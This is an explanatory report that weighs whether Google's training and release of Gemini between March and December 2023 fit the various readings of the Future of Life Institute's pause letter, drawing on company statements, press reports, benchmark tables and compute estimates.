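# Google DeepMind's development of Gemini in the six months after the 2023 pause letter

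## What the pause letter asked of AI companies

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. A few weeks later, in April, Google merged its two AI research units, Google Brain and DeepMind, into Google DeepMind under Demis Hassabis. Google worked on Gemini, a family of AI models, during those six months and announced it on 6 December. Whether Google ignored the letter depends on exactly what the institute had asked for, which is less obvious than the headlines suggested.

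### Google's position in March 2023

OpenAI, a San Francisco company backed heavily by Microsoft, released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. By January more than 100 million people were using it, Murray (2023) wrote in an article for the University of California. On 14 March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, a considerably stronger model.

Google was behind, at least in what the public could use. Google Brain and DeepMind were still separate organisations. Bard, Google's answer to ChatGPT, opened to users in the US and UK only on 21 March, the day before the date on the letter. In *Try Bard and share your feedback*, Hsiao and Collins (2023) presented it as an experiment running on a "lightweight" version of LaMDA, one of Google's language models, and promised more capable models later. 9to5Google reported when Bard was first announced that the smaller version needed much less computing power,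 so Google could serve more people with it. The launch was hasty, and Bard got a question about the James Webb telescope wrong at the launch event, as the news agency AFP recalled in *In just one year, Google turns AI setbacks into dominance*, published by Prothom Alo.

Google had better models than Bard in its laboratories, but none it had published came close to GPT-4. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test across 57 subjects, GPT-4 scored 86.4% in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), and the best outside result OpenAI listed was 75.2%, from Google's Flan-PaLM. On a set of Python programming tasks, GPT-4 scored 67.0% and Google's PaLM scored 26.2%, again the best outside result listed. OpenAI chose these comparisons and could include only what its rivals had made public.

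### How a company trains a model

Companies build models of this kind in two stages. In pretraining, which is long and expensive, the model learns to predict the next word across a vast body of text. Fine-tuning is shorter and shapes how the model behaves. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4 with human feedback. People judged its outputs, and further training made it more likely to produce the kind they preferred. A company may not release a model to customers until much later. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, and the company spent the seven months before its release testing and adjusting it.

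Most of what a model can do comes from pretraining. In its launch announcement, *GPT-4*, OpenAI said that the model's capabilities came mainly from pretraining and that fine-tuning shaped how it responded. For the technical report, OpenAI tested the model on the multiple-choice sections of various exams before and after fine-tuning, and the average scores were about the same.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). It is useful because a model's error in predicting text falls along a regular curve as compute rises. OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final error by fitting the curve L(C) = aC^b + c to models trained with up to ten thousand times less compute. Here L is the error, C is the compute, a and b are fitted constants, and c is the error that remains however much compute is added. OpenAI did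 not publish GPT-4's training compute or size, citing competition and safety.

### The request, clause by clause

In *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the Future of Life Institute called on "all AI labs" to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" their training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4". It wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable, and include all key actors", and said governments should impose a moratorium if the companies could not arrange the pause quickly.

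Two later documents from the Future of Life Institute help interpret the letter: *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), from 31 March, and *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), a paper for governments from 12 April. Neither binds the signatories, who signed only the letter, and the FAQ includes a disclaimer to that effect.

The letter called on "all AI labs", but in the FAQ the Future of Life Institute narrowed this to a "very small pool of actors" able to train at this scale. Google was clearly one of them, since the institute's April paper gave GPT-4 and Google's PaLM as its two examples of the most advanced models. The body of the letter names only one company, OpenAI. The institute quoted OpenAI's own suggestion that laboratories might someday need to limit the growth of compute, and added, "That point is now." A footnote cites an interview in which Hassabis urged caution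 as evidence that the leading laboratories admit the risks.

The letter called for an immediate pause, but neither it nor the institute's FAQ mentioned training runs already under way. To pause something normally means to stop doing it, so a company halfway through pretraining a model stronger than GPT-4 should have halted. There is some support for a softer reading, in which the pause applied only to new runs. The OpenAI passage that the institute endorsed is about independent review "before starting to train future systems", and Akhil (2023), in *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*, listed governance measures to put in place before laboratories "train even larger models". The literal reading is still more natural, because the softer one would have exempted a run that began the day before the letter.

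The starting date of the six months is slightly uncertain. The letter is dated 22 March 2023, but the Future of Life Institute was still circulating it under embargo when somebody shared it on social media, and the press reported it widely on 29 March. The six months therefore end on either 22 or 29 September. The institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) uses the earlier date, but the later one is fairer to a company that had no public letter to respond to until 29 March.

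Six months was also only a minimum, and the letter set no explicit condition for ending the pause. In its FAQ, the Future of Life Institute dropped the "at least" and asked for six months, but its April paper described a pause with no end date, lasting until laboratories had protocols to ensure their systems were safe. Narayan, Hu and colleagues at Reuters had understood the letter that way from the start, describing a halt until developers had shared safety protocols in place and independent experts had audited them (*Elon Musk and others urge AI pause, citing ‘risks to society’*). The institute conceded in the FAQ that its wider governance proposals would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months".

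The word "training" could cover both pretraining and fine-tuning. It more likely means pretraining, because most capability comes from that stage and because the institute described its target in April as experiments to "further scale up the size and general capabilities" of the strongest systems. OpenAI used the word in the same narrow sense. Carrier Management (2023) quoted its spokeswoman Hannah Wong on 29 March as saying that the company had spent more than six months on safety "after GPT-4 finished training".

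Her remark exposes a large gap in the request. If "training" meant only pretraining, a company that had finished pretraining a model stronger than GPT-4 the day before the letter appeared could have spent six months fine-tuning it and released it in the autumn without breaking the letter's terms. OpenAI had just followed much the same schedule. The institute did not ask for a limit on releases. It wrote in the FAQ that systems already on the market could stay in use, and it did not mention models that had been trained but not yet released. In April, however, it wrote of a pause on the "production" of more powerful systems, a looser word that might include fine-tuning.

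The letter gave no measure for "more powerful than GPT-4", as Kahn (2023) pointed out on 29 March in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*. Test results are the obvious measure, but a company gets them only after training, when it is too late to comply. OpenAI had forecast some of GPT-4's abilities from small training runs but admitted that others remained hard to predict. Compute is easier to use because a company plans it in advance. In the FAQ, the Future of Life Institute called compute a good proxy for power and suggested that a pause might cover training runs above "some threshold", but it did not propose a number.

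Setting a compute threshold at GPT-4's level would have required knowing GPT-4's training compute, which OpenAI was keeping secret. For its April paper, the Future of Life Institute used an estimate from Ben Cottier of Epoch, a research group that tracks AI training. He estimated that GPT-4 used about 700% more compute than the next largest model, Google's Minerva, or roughly eight times as much. If that is right, Google could have trained a model with several times the compute of anything it had published and still stayed below the threshold. But the institute expected better algorithms to reduce the resources needed, so a newer model might beat GPT-4 on tests with less compute. The letter doesn't specify whether compute or test performance should count.

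However "more powerful than GPT-4" was defined, the pause would have affected companies unequally. OpenAI could have kept selling GPT-4 during the pause, while Google could at most have trained a model to match it.

A company that quietly postponed a training run would not have met the request, because the pause had to be public. The letter did not specify how anyone would verify the pause, as Kahn noted. The institute's suggestions in April included chip firmware that could alert regulators to large unauthorised training runs, and government monitoring of data centres. Both were for governments to build, and a laboratory could not have used them in March 2023.

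The clause about "all key actors" shows that the institute wanted the leading developers to pause together. In the FAQ, it wrote that the laboratories would probably like to pause but felt competitive pressure, and that a public commitment by all of them would relieve that pressure. It gave no advice on what one laboratory should do if the others carried on. A company could have read "all AI labs" on its own as a request to stop unilaterally, but "include all key actors" gave it a reason to wait for the others.

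*Request to AGI organizations*, a post from the time on the forum LessWrong, asked laboratories to publish the conditions under which they would pause, such as a particular rival agreeing to terms. One commenter wanted each laboratory to say at what point its own work would be so dangerous that it would stop even if its rivals continued. Another thought the companies' silence made sense because a joint statement might violate antitrust law.

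The letter called on governments to step in if the companies did not act "quickly", but it set no deadline and named no government. Kahn reported that Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher who opposed the letter, wrote on Twitter that a moratorium was unrealistic without government enforcement, which would be "awful innovation policy". The institute did not push very hard for a government moratorium, which is not among the seven recommendations in its April paper. The closest is that governments should grant access to large amounts of computing power only to developers who have completed a risk assessment.

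The letter asked AI labs and independent experts to spend the pause writing shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. The protocols were meant to ensure that systems following them were "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". This is the standard of proof in criminal trials, but the letter contains no test for applying it to a language model. The footnote meant to show legal precedent cites a considerably weaker standard, an OECD principle that AI systems should not pose "unreasonable safety risk".

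The institute said that AI development in general could continue. It wanted laboratories to focus on making existing systems "more accurate, safe, interpretable", among other qualities, which would have allowed Google to keep improving Bard and PaLM. The line between permitted and paused work is unclear here too, because a more accurate model is usually also more capable.

### Who signed

Institute staff wrote the letter after consulting the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several non-profits. The other signatories first saw it when the institute asked them to sign. Elon Musk, whose foundation was the institute's main funder according to Narayan and colleagues, was the most famous signatory. Kahn counted over 1,100 signatories on 29 March. The institute reported more than 30,000 in its newsletter on 31 March, but gave the total as 27,565 in its 5 May copy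 of the letter.

Some of the early signatures were false. Kelly reported in *Tech pioneers call for six-month pause of "out-of-control" AI development* that Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, denied having signed. The institute blamed the false signatures on the leak and said it had since verified the prominent signatories.

DeepMind employees were among the real signatories. Perrigo (2023), in *Elon Musk Signs Open Letter Urging AI Labs to Pump the Brakes*, found at least four Google staff on the list, three of them from DeepMind, though he could not check every signature. The copy of 5 May, made after the institute verified signatures, lists three DeepMind employees: Victoria Krakovna and Ramana Kumar, research scientists, and Zachary Kenton, a senior research scientist. The LessWrong post reported seven signatories who were scientists or engineers at DeepMind, none at Anthropic and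 probably none at OpenAI. Krakovna co-founded the Future of Life Institute, so her signature is little evidence of opinion inside DeepMind. Not everyone who signed wanted a literal pause. One signatory commented under the LessWrong post that the aim was to get governments and the public thinking about regulation, and that they might not have signed if they had expected the letter to lead to a pause.

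Two heads of smaller AI companies, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture, signed the letter. The heads of the leading laboratories did not. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, briefly appeared on the list of signatories, but the institute confirmed that he had not signed. Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, quoted his complaint that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause" and counted Hassabis among those who had not signed. Google had not commented by 29 March. Two days later, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, would not commit to a pause, as Mollman (2023) reported in *Google CEO won’t commit to pausing A.I. development after experts warn*.

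## What Google built and released between March and December 2023

When Pichai declined on 31 March to commit to a pause, researchers from Google Brain and DeepMind were already working together on a rival to GPT-4. The dates of the merger and of each release come from Google's own announcements. For the months in between, outsiders have relied mostly on anonymous sources in the press and a few remarks by executives. Some of the people in charge gave fuller accounts in 2026. The six months the letter asked for ended in late September, shortly after the first reports that outside companies were trying an early version of Gemini.

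| Date | Event | Kind of evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early 2023 | Brain and DeepMind start work on a joint model | Later recollection, press report |
| March 2023 | The press first reports the project, with the name Gemini | Press report |
| 20 April 2023 | Google announces the merger | Company statement |
| 10 May 2023 | Google releases PaLM 2 and describes Gemini as "still in training" | Company statement |
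| 14 September 2023 | A few outside companies reportedly have an early version of Gemini | Press report |
| 3 November 2023 | Hassabis describes Gemini as still in "training or fine-tuning" | Company statement, in an interview |
| 6 December 2023 | Google announces Gemini 1.0 and releases Pro | Company statement |
| 8 February 2024 | Google releases Ultra | Company statement |

### The origins of Gemini

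Before Gemini, Google had several overlapping AI projects. Jeff Dean, who had run Google Brain, described them in Latent Space's *Owning the AI Pareto Frontier*, a podcast interview from February 2026. Brain was building large language models, other teams in Brain and Google Research were building multimodal models, which handle images or sound as well as text, and DeepMind had its own efforts, including Chinchilla and Flamingo. Dean wrote a short memo saying that they were "being stupid by fragmenting our resources" and should train one model together. By his account, Gemini began with that memo, and he chose the name, which is Latin for "twins". In a 2026 conversation published by The Transcript Desk, *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next*, Oriol Vinyals, who had led similar work at DeepMind, said he believed they started in early 2023.

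WIRED reported in March 2025 that Dean, Hassabis and James Manyika, Google's senior vice president of technology and society, took a plan for one joint model to the board after ChatGPT came out.

Jon Victor and Amir Efrati first reported the project in The Information, in an article about the two laboratories joining forces to chase OpenAI. SiliconANGLE (2023) wrote on 20 April that the article had appeared in March. It probably came out after OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March, because it described a rival to that model. According to a summary in The Decoder's *Gemini*, work had begun "in recent weeks" and could take months. The model would have a trillion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and Google was training it on tens of thousands of its own AI chips, called TPUs.

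The press report is fairly consistent with Vinyals's recollection, and together they indicate that the Gemini project began before the pause letter. They don't show that Google had begun training the largest Gemini model by then.

### How the merger sped the work

Google announced the merger on 20 April, about four weeks after the date on the letter, and its leaders said they wanted to move faster. In Pichai and Hassabis's *Google DeepMind*, Pichai told employees that a single team with Google's computing resources would "significantly accelerate our progress in AI". Hassabis (2023), in *Announcing Google DeepMind*, told his staff that they needed "greater speed" and simpler decision-making. Both men promised to build the new systems safely and responsibly, and neither mentioned the letter. Dean became chief scientist for both Google DeepMind and Google Research. His first project would be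 "a series of powerful, multimodal AI models", evidently Gemini, though Pichai did not use the name.

Hassabis gave a longer explanation in July, when Patel (2023), in *Inside Google's big AI shuffle*, asked him whether Google had merged the laboratories in reaction to ChatGPT. He agreed that the merger followed ChatGPT but called the connection "more indirect". He said the public's appetite for chatbots had shown that AI was ready for use outside the laboratory, and that Google's leaders had concluded they should streamline their efforts and focus more on products.

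The biggest gain from the merger was probably computing power. A large training run needs thousands of chips working on the same calculation at once, so two laboratories that split a company's chips cannot each train as large a model as they could together. Google had also rationed chips internally. In the Latent Space interview, host Shawn Wang repeated a criticism from someone who had worked at both Google and OpenAI, who said that OpenAI would bet everything on one project, while everyone at Google had a quota. Dean said he would "somewhat agree". Fortune (2026) also attributed the merger to the need to pool "enormous compute power" for models like Gemini. Ynetnews' *AI wars* took the same explanation from The Information's original story in 2023, so it is not just hindsight.

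Google used the pooled chips to train Gemini Ultra on TPUv4s, which it installs in groups of 4,096 called SuperPods. *Gemini*, the technical report on the models, describes connecting SuperPods in several data centres to train a single model, and calls this a significant increase in scale over PaLM 2 (Gemini Team, 2023).

With that many chips, some are always failing. The usual remedy is to save the model to storage at intervals and return to the last saved copy after a failure, which wastes time. The Gemini Team instead kept spare copies in the chips' working memory and restarted from those. The share of time spent on useful new computation in the largest training job rose from 85% to 97%, so the team could do about 14% more training in the same number of days. Google might have made this engineering improvement without merging Google Brain and DeepMind.

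Gemini also benefited from pooling people and code. Dean later wrote that many of the Brain staff on Gemini came from the PaLM projects and many of the DeepMind staff from Chinchilla. According to the technical report, the Gemini Team ran the training with Pathways, software from the Google side that lets one program control the entire run. To decide how much data the largest models needed, the team followed DeepMind's Chinchilla research on how to divide a fixed amount of computing between a larger model and more data. Its method for handling images drew on DeepMind's Flamingo and on models from Google Research.

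The formal merger deserves only part of the credit, however. The two groups were cooperating on Gemini before 20 April, and in July Hassabis told Patel that the new unit's structure was "still evolving" and that he expected a single unified entity by the end of the summer. By then most of the pause window had passed. Combining teams in London and California, eight hours apart, also made collaboration harder, as Dean admitted to The Transcript Desk. Google's leaders have consistently said that the merger helped. In Google's *Building for our AI future*, a staff note from April 2024, Pichai said that closer work with DeepMind's teams had accelerated Gemini. Hassabis was still describing the faster pace two years later in The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis says Google DeepMind had to return to its startup roots* (2026). But these leaders made the decision to merge, and nobody can check how quickly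 Gemini would have arrived without it.

Before the merger, DeepMind had been a separate company within Alphabet, Google's parent, with a remit to pursue general AI and scientific discovery. It now had to work much more closely with Google's product teams. Hassabis told Patel that even Google had to "pick our bets carefully", and that the merged unit would remove overlapping projects. Fortune (2023) reported that Google Research lost the Brain team but continued under Manyika, working on subjects including privacy, quantum computing, health and responsible AI.

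Google was also becoming less open, though this began before the merger. *Google shared AI knowledge with the world until ChatGPT caught up*, a newspaper report based on two anonymous sources, described a meeting held about three months after ChatGPT's launch. Dean told research staff there that Google would share papers only after turning the work into products.

### Gemini in training, May to August

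The clearest evidence about Gemini's training comes from Google's annual developer conference, I/O, on 10 May. Pichai announced PaLM 2 and more than 25 products and features that used it, and Google moved Bard to the new model. Pichai also mentioned "our next-generation foundation model, Gemini, which is still in training" (Google, 2023), and said Google would make it available in various sizes "once fine-tuned and rigorously tested for safety".

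Pichai, Google's chief executive, said this publicly seven weeks after the date on the letter, well inside the pause window. He spoke of fine-tuning as something still to come, so by "training" he must have meant pretraining the company's next generation of models.

Pichai did not say which Gemini model he meant. The Gemini Team experimented on smaller models to choose its mix of training data, and it reported hardware failures "during the development leading up to the Ultra model". The training run under way in May could have been Ultra, one of the smaller Gemini models or a trial that Google never released. He said it was "still early", which fits any of these.

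There was less news over the summer. *Google DeepMind Gemini* (Thompson, 2026) logs press reports and company remarks about the project by date. In late June, Hassabis told WIRED that Gemini was still in development and would take a number of months. In July, according to the *Wall Street Journal*, he told staff that it would be available later that year. The Information reported in August that Vinyals, Dean and Koray Kavukcuoglu, another longtime DeepMind executive, were in charge of the project and oversaw hundreds of employees. Hassabis had a smaller part in running Gemini than his title suggests. Two sources said in *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle* that he handed its management to deputies soon after getting it started in 2023.

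The August story also reported that Google's lawyers were closely examining the training data and had once made researchers remove textbook material because they feared copyright holders would object. So Google did interrupt some of its work on Gemini, but to deal with a legal risk.

### From early testers to release

On 14 September, The Information reported that Google had given a small group of companies an early version of Gemini, citing three people with direct knowledge. This was about a week before the earlier of the two possible end dates for the pause. Reuters' *Google nears release of AI software Gemini* (2023) repeated the story the next day without adding its own confirmation.

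If the report is right, Google had pretrained at least one Gemini model by mid-September and made it usable enough to show to customers. That model was probably not Ultra, because *Google Tests OpenAI Competitor Gemini AI*, a summary of the same story, says Google was still holding back a more advanced version comparable to GPT-4. A week later, The Information reported that Google and OpenAI were racing to launch multimodal models and that OpenAI was hurrying to add image features to GPT-4 before Gemini came out.

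Google took longer than the September reports suggested. On 24 October Pichai told investors that the company was still "getting the model ready". Thompson's log for 3 November quotes Hassabis telling CNBC that Gemini was "still in sort of training or fine-tuning". He may have meant that Google was still pretraining Gemini, that it had finished pretraining and moved on to fine-tuning, or that different models in the family had reached different stages.

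Google announced Gemini 1.0 on 6 December, in three sizes. It added Pro, the middle one, to Bard in the United States the same day and made it available to cloud customers on 13 December. Nano, the smallest, was designed to run on phones. *Google’s Gemini AI launches to the public* (Liedtke and O'Brien, 2023) reported that Google's search engine would get Gemini later. Google reported that Ultra, the largest, had better results than GPT-4 on most tests, but did not release it until 8 February 2024. Pichai said that day that the company was "already well underway" with training the next generation, and a week later Google announced Gemini 1.5 Pro.

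### Safety checks before release

Google presented its safety work as a condition of releasing Gemini. Pichai had said this in May, and the Gemini Team later described a sequence of impact assessments, model policies, evaluations and measures against harm that preceded the company's decision on deployment. Google also filtered harmful material out of the training data. Apart from that filtering, the checks governed the release of models rather than their training, which was the subject of the pause letter.

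Ultra is the best example of Google holding something back. At the launch, Hassabis told Platformer in *Google unveils Gemini* that the model was in a kind of beta while Google carried out safety checks and further fine-tuning. Customers waited two months, though not all of the delay was caution, since Google spent some of it improving the product.

Google's handling of Bard that spring gives some reason to doubt how firm its reviews were. *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg investigation reprinted in Insurance Journal, reports that an employee wrote in an internal message in February, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch." Nearly 7,000 colleagues saw the message. In March, members of a team under a manager named Gennai judged that Bard could cause harm and was not ready. People familiar with the matter said that she overruled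 them, and Google opened Bard to the public shortly afterwards. Gennai said that the decision was not hers alone, and that she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed the analysis up to others in the company.

Google kept up the pace after that launch. Later in 2023 The Information reported that legal reviews of new Bard features could start and finish in a day, and that a feature that might once have taken a quarter to prepare now took a week. All of this shows the pressure on reviewers while Google was building Gemini, but it concerns Bard and is not evidence that anyone overruled a review of Gemini.

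### What Google has not published

The technical report gives the sizes of the two Nano models, 1.8 billion and 3.25 billion parameters, and explains how the Gemini Team detected faulty chips that silently corrupted calculations. Its sections on the models' design, hardware and data do not give Ultra's size, the number of chips, the total training compute or the dates of any training run. The reported trillion parameters therefore remain unconfirmed. OpenAI was just as secretive about GPT-4, which makes it hard to compare with Ultra by anything except test results.

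The most important missing information is when Gemini was trained. Thompson estimates that training started in May 2023 and ended in November. The Gemini Team wrote that pretraining Pro took "a matter of weeks" with a fraction of Ultra's resources. It also expected silent data corruption to affect training every week or two at Gemini's scale. Both remarks suggest that Ultra's run lasted at least several weeks, but neither shows when it took place.

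Ultra's pretraining very probably overlapped with the pause window. Google published the model's test results with the launch on 6 December, so pretraining must have finished before then. If it had begun after 29 September, the later end of the pause window, Google would have had less than ten weeks to pretrain its largest model, fine-tune it and test it. That would have been very fast, and the training Pichai described in May would have been for something else. Google has not said whether the run had started by 22 March or finished before the six months ended.

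## Whether Google's schedule fits any reading of the letter

There are at least five ways to read the letter's request: a ban on training any model stronger than GPT-4, a cap on training compute, a ban on releasing a stronger model, a duty to stop only if everyone else stopped, or a call to spend six months writing shared safety rules. Google very probably broke the ban on training and probably exceeded the cap on compute. It complied with the ban on release, because it released nothing stronger than GPT-4 during the proposed pause, and with the conditional duty, because its rivals never all stopped. Neither of those two readings required it to stop training. Google did some safety work with other companies, though much less than the Future of Life Institute had asked for.

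### Training a model more powerful than GPT-4

Under a literal reading of the letter, Google should not have trained any system more powerful than GPT-4 between late March and late September 2023. Ultra is the only Gemini model that matters here, because Pro scored below GPT-4 on eight of the nine text tests in Google's main comparison. Google was very probably pretraining Ultra during at least part of that period, since starting after 22 September would have left it less than eleven weeks before the announcement. Whether Google's schedule fits this reading therefore depends mostly on whether Ultra was more powerful than GPT-4.

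Google's best-known evidence that Gemini was more powerful than GPT-4 is its score of 90.0% on MMLU, just above the 89.8% that the test's creators give for human experts. A Google product page listed this score beside GPT-4's 86.4%, with a note that the prompting techniques differed.

GPT-4 got its 86.4% with five-shot prompting, in which the model sees five sample questions with their answers before the real one. Ultra got its 90.0% by reasoning through each question in writing 32 times. If enough of the 32 answers agreed, that answer counted. Otherwise, the model fell back on a single answer without written reasoning. *Gemini*, the technical report, has scores for both models under both methods, along with results for the other text tests and MMMU, a set of college-level questions about images.

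| Test | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU, 32 reasoned attempts | 90.04% | 87.29% |
| MMLU, five-shot | 83.7% | 86.4% |
| GSM8K, grade-school mathematics | 94.4% | 92.0% |
| MATH, competition mathematics | 53.2% | 52.9% |
| BIG-Bench-Hard, mixed reasoning tasks | 83.6% | 83.1% |
| HumanEval, Python programming | 74.4% | 67.0% |
| Natural2Code, Python programming | 74.9% | 73.9% |
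| DROP, reading comprehension (F1 score) | 82.4 | 80.9 |
| HellaSwag, common sense | 87.8% | 95.3% |
| WMT23, translation (BLEURT score) | 74.4 | 73.8 |
| MMMU, one attempt | 59.4% | 56.8% |

With five-shot prompting, GPT-4 scored 2.7 points higher than Ultra on MMLU. Allowing 32 attempts raised Ultra's score by 6.3 points and GPT-4's by only 0.9. Google chose the 32-attempt method and reported that it worked best for Ultra. There is still a case for preferring the higher figures, because people who want to get the most out of a model will prompt it well.

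Google also said Ultra set new records on 30 of 32 tests. To set a record, Ultra had to beat the best earlier result from any model, which often wasn't GPT-4's. Eleven of the 30 were video or speech tests, and on some of the image tests another Google model held the previous record.

Ultra beat GPT-4 on eight of the nine text tests, or seven if MMLU is five-shot. Three of those leads were under one point. Gaps this small don't mean much, as the Gemini Team's HellaSwag results show. A hundred extra training steps on web pages related to that test raised Ultra's score to 96.0% with one example in the prompt, against 92.3% for GPT-4. The team left that result out of its main comparison.

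Ultra was therefore probably a little more powerful than GPT-4, though not on everything. Google advertised Ultra as the better model, so it can't easily argue that Ultra wasn't more powerful.

A more interesting defence is that Google could not have known this in advance. In *Demis Hassabis*, an early 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Hassabis said that developers can often predict a model's training error, but that "the downstream capabilities sometimes don't follow". By his account, nobody at Google could have been sure in April 2023 how Ultra would do on MMLU.

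A company can test a model's capabilities before training ends, and Google evidently did. When Pichai said in May that Gemini was still in training, he added that Google was already seeing "impressive multimodal capabilities not seen in prior models". A company that wanted to comply with the letter could have stopped training once the model's test results approached GPT-4's.

Google's intentions also count against it. A Reuters story in The Hindu, based on The Information's reporting, described Gemini as intended to compete with GPT-4. This weakens the plea of ignorance, but it doesn't settle the matter, because "compete" might mean only matching GPT-4, and Google could have tried to beat it and failed. Google was trying to build a model at least as good as GPT-4, and the result was slightly better on most tests, so it very probably did not comply with the letter's literal request.

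### Using more compute than GPT-4

A limit on compute avoids the problem of prediction because a company plans its compute in advance, but neither Google nor OpenAI has published its figures. The best outside estimates are from Epoch AI. The Future of Life Institute relied on Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4 in April 2023.

| Model | Estimated training compute | Uncertainty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PaLM 2 | 7.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | "Likely": within a factor of 10 |
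| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 8.2 × 10²⁴ to 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Gemini Ultra | 5.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP | "Speculative": within a factor of 31 |

The central figures for GPT-4 and Ultra are from Epoch AI's list of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, which labels both low-precision. The PaLM 2 figure and the range for GPT-4 are from *Compute-intensive models*, a 2025 copy of Epoch AI's database. Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains these precision labels, which stand for ranges that should contain the true value 90% of the time.

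PaLM 2's training compute is the easiest of the three to estimate. A common rule of thumb is to multiply a model's parameters by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in its training data, and then by six. CNBC had reported leaked figures of 340 billion parameters and 3.6 trillion tokens, which give about 7.3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is about a third of the estimate for GPT-4, so Google could have trained PaLM 2 in the window without coming near the limit.

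The central estimate of Gemini Ultra's training compute is about 2.4 times GPT-4's and nearly seven times PaLM 2's. It is above the top of the range for GPT-4, but the range for Ultra is so wide that this is only weak evidence that Ultra used more compute than GPT-4.

Epoch AI had no direct information about Ultra's training run, so it combined guesses about the hardware with the model's test scores. The compute estimate therefore relies partly on the same evidence as the benchmark comparison, and the two are not independent. Epoch AI also tested its method of inferring compute from scores, using models whose compute it knew, and was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. That error is almost as large as the estimated gap in compute between Ultra and GPT-4.

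The better evidence is Hassabis's statement to Dwarkesh Patel that Gemini 1 used "roughly the same amount of compute, maybe slightly more" than the rumoured figure for GPT-4. Patel had just suggested that other laboratories got more out of their compute than Google did, so Hassabis had a reason to make the number sound modest. Before the launch, however, the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis had forecast that Google would exceed GPT-4's pretraining compute fivefold by the end of 2023.

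Google probably went over the limit, though if Hassabis's description is accurate it may not have been by much. Google could fairly complain that OpenAI was keeping the limit secret, and that secrecy would excuse a company that had tried to stay under the limit and misjudged. But a public estimate of GPT-4's compute existed by April 2023, and a company that wanted to comply could have stayed well below it. Google instead trained at about GPT-4's scale or above.

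### Releasing a stronger model

If the institute had only wanted companies to hold back the release of stronger models, Google would easily have complied. It announced Gemini 259 days after 22 March and 75 days after the window closed on 22 September. Counting from the first wide reporting of the letter on 29 March, the figures are 252 and 68 days. Google initially released only Pro and Nano, both weaker than GPT-4. It released Ultra on 8 February 2024, 139 days after 22 September.

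Google came closest to a breach in mid-September, when it reportedly gave a few companies early, private access to Gemini. They received a relatively large version of the model but not the largest, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Nears Release of Gemini AI to Rival OpenAI* (2023). PaLM 2, which Google released during the window, scored 78.4% on MMLU, well behind GPT-4.

However, a company can release a model late without pausing its training. It could train a model from March to September, fine-tune it in the autumn and launch it in December, and Google's schedule looks much like that.

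The release test is also so lenient that nearly the whole industry would count as having paused in 2023, though no one described it that way at the time. The Gemini Team compared its models with others from Anthropic, Inflection, xAI and Meta, and none of those beat GPT-4 on MMLU. OpenAI did not release GPT-4 Turbo, an improved version of GPT-4, until 6 November.

It would still be interesting if the letter had delayed Gemini's release. In *Introducing Gemini*, Pichai and Hassabis (2023) attributed the wait for Ultra to further fine-tuning and safety checks, including red-teaming, in which outsiders try to make a model misbehave. They did not mention the letter.

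The timing doesn't suggest a response to the letter either. Pichai had already said in May that Google would fine-tune and test Gemini before releasing it, and the two-month wait for Ultra began after the six months had ended. Some of that wait was commercial preparation. A January 2024 Google announcement, recorded in *Google DeepMind Gemini*, named Samsung as one of the first partners to test Ultra. That same week, Google was putting the smaller models into Samsung's phones. The letter may have made people at Google more cautious in private, but the reasons they gave in public were the usual ones for finishing a product.

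### Stopping only if everyone stopped

The letter asked for a pause that would include "all key actors". One could read this to mean that Google had to pause only if OpenAI and the other leading developers did too. They did not all pause, so on this reading Google had no duty to pause.

This is a reasonable argument, because a company that stops alone may fall behind. The institute itself thought that competition kept the laboratories going. Six months later its president, Max Tegmark, still held that view, telling The Guardian (2023) that a "race to the bottom" had kept technology executives from halting.

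Every other laboratory could make the same excuse. If each waits for the rest, they all comply and nobody stops, which can't be what the institute wanted. A more sensible version of the condition would require each company to announce that it would stop if its rivals did, and to help bring that about. The institute didn't think the companies had done this. In September its executive director, Anthony Aguirre, complained that they acknowledged a possible need for a pause but were "unable or unwilling to say when or even how" it might happen.

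The companies could work together. In July 2023, midway through the six months, Google joined its main rivals in two safety initiatives, but neither included a pause. Google did not break a conditional duty to pause, because the condition was never met, though it may have done nothing to help meet it.

### Using the time to write safety rules

The institute wanted laboratories to spend the pause on shared, externally audited safety protocols. A company could in principle do this while continuing its training runs. If Google had done so, it could claim to have honoured the letter's purpose despite ignoring its main request.

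The best evidence in Google's favor is from July. On July 21, the White House announced voluntary commitments from seven companies, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta. The commitments included testing new models before release, partly with independent experts, and sharing information about risks. Five days later, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft announced the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety research and common practices.

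This was real cooperation between competitors within four months of the letter, but its content is a fairly poor match for what the institute had described.

- The institute wanted detailed protocols for designing and developing advanced AI. The White House commitments were general promises, and the testing they covered came before release rather than before training.
- The institute wanted independent experts to audit and oversee the rules. The commitments gave outsiders a part in testing models, but no outside body had the power to check that a company kept its word, and the companies themselves had founded the forum.
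- The institute wanted systems to be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Neither initiative set a standard anywhere near that.

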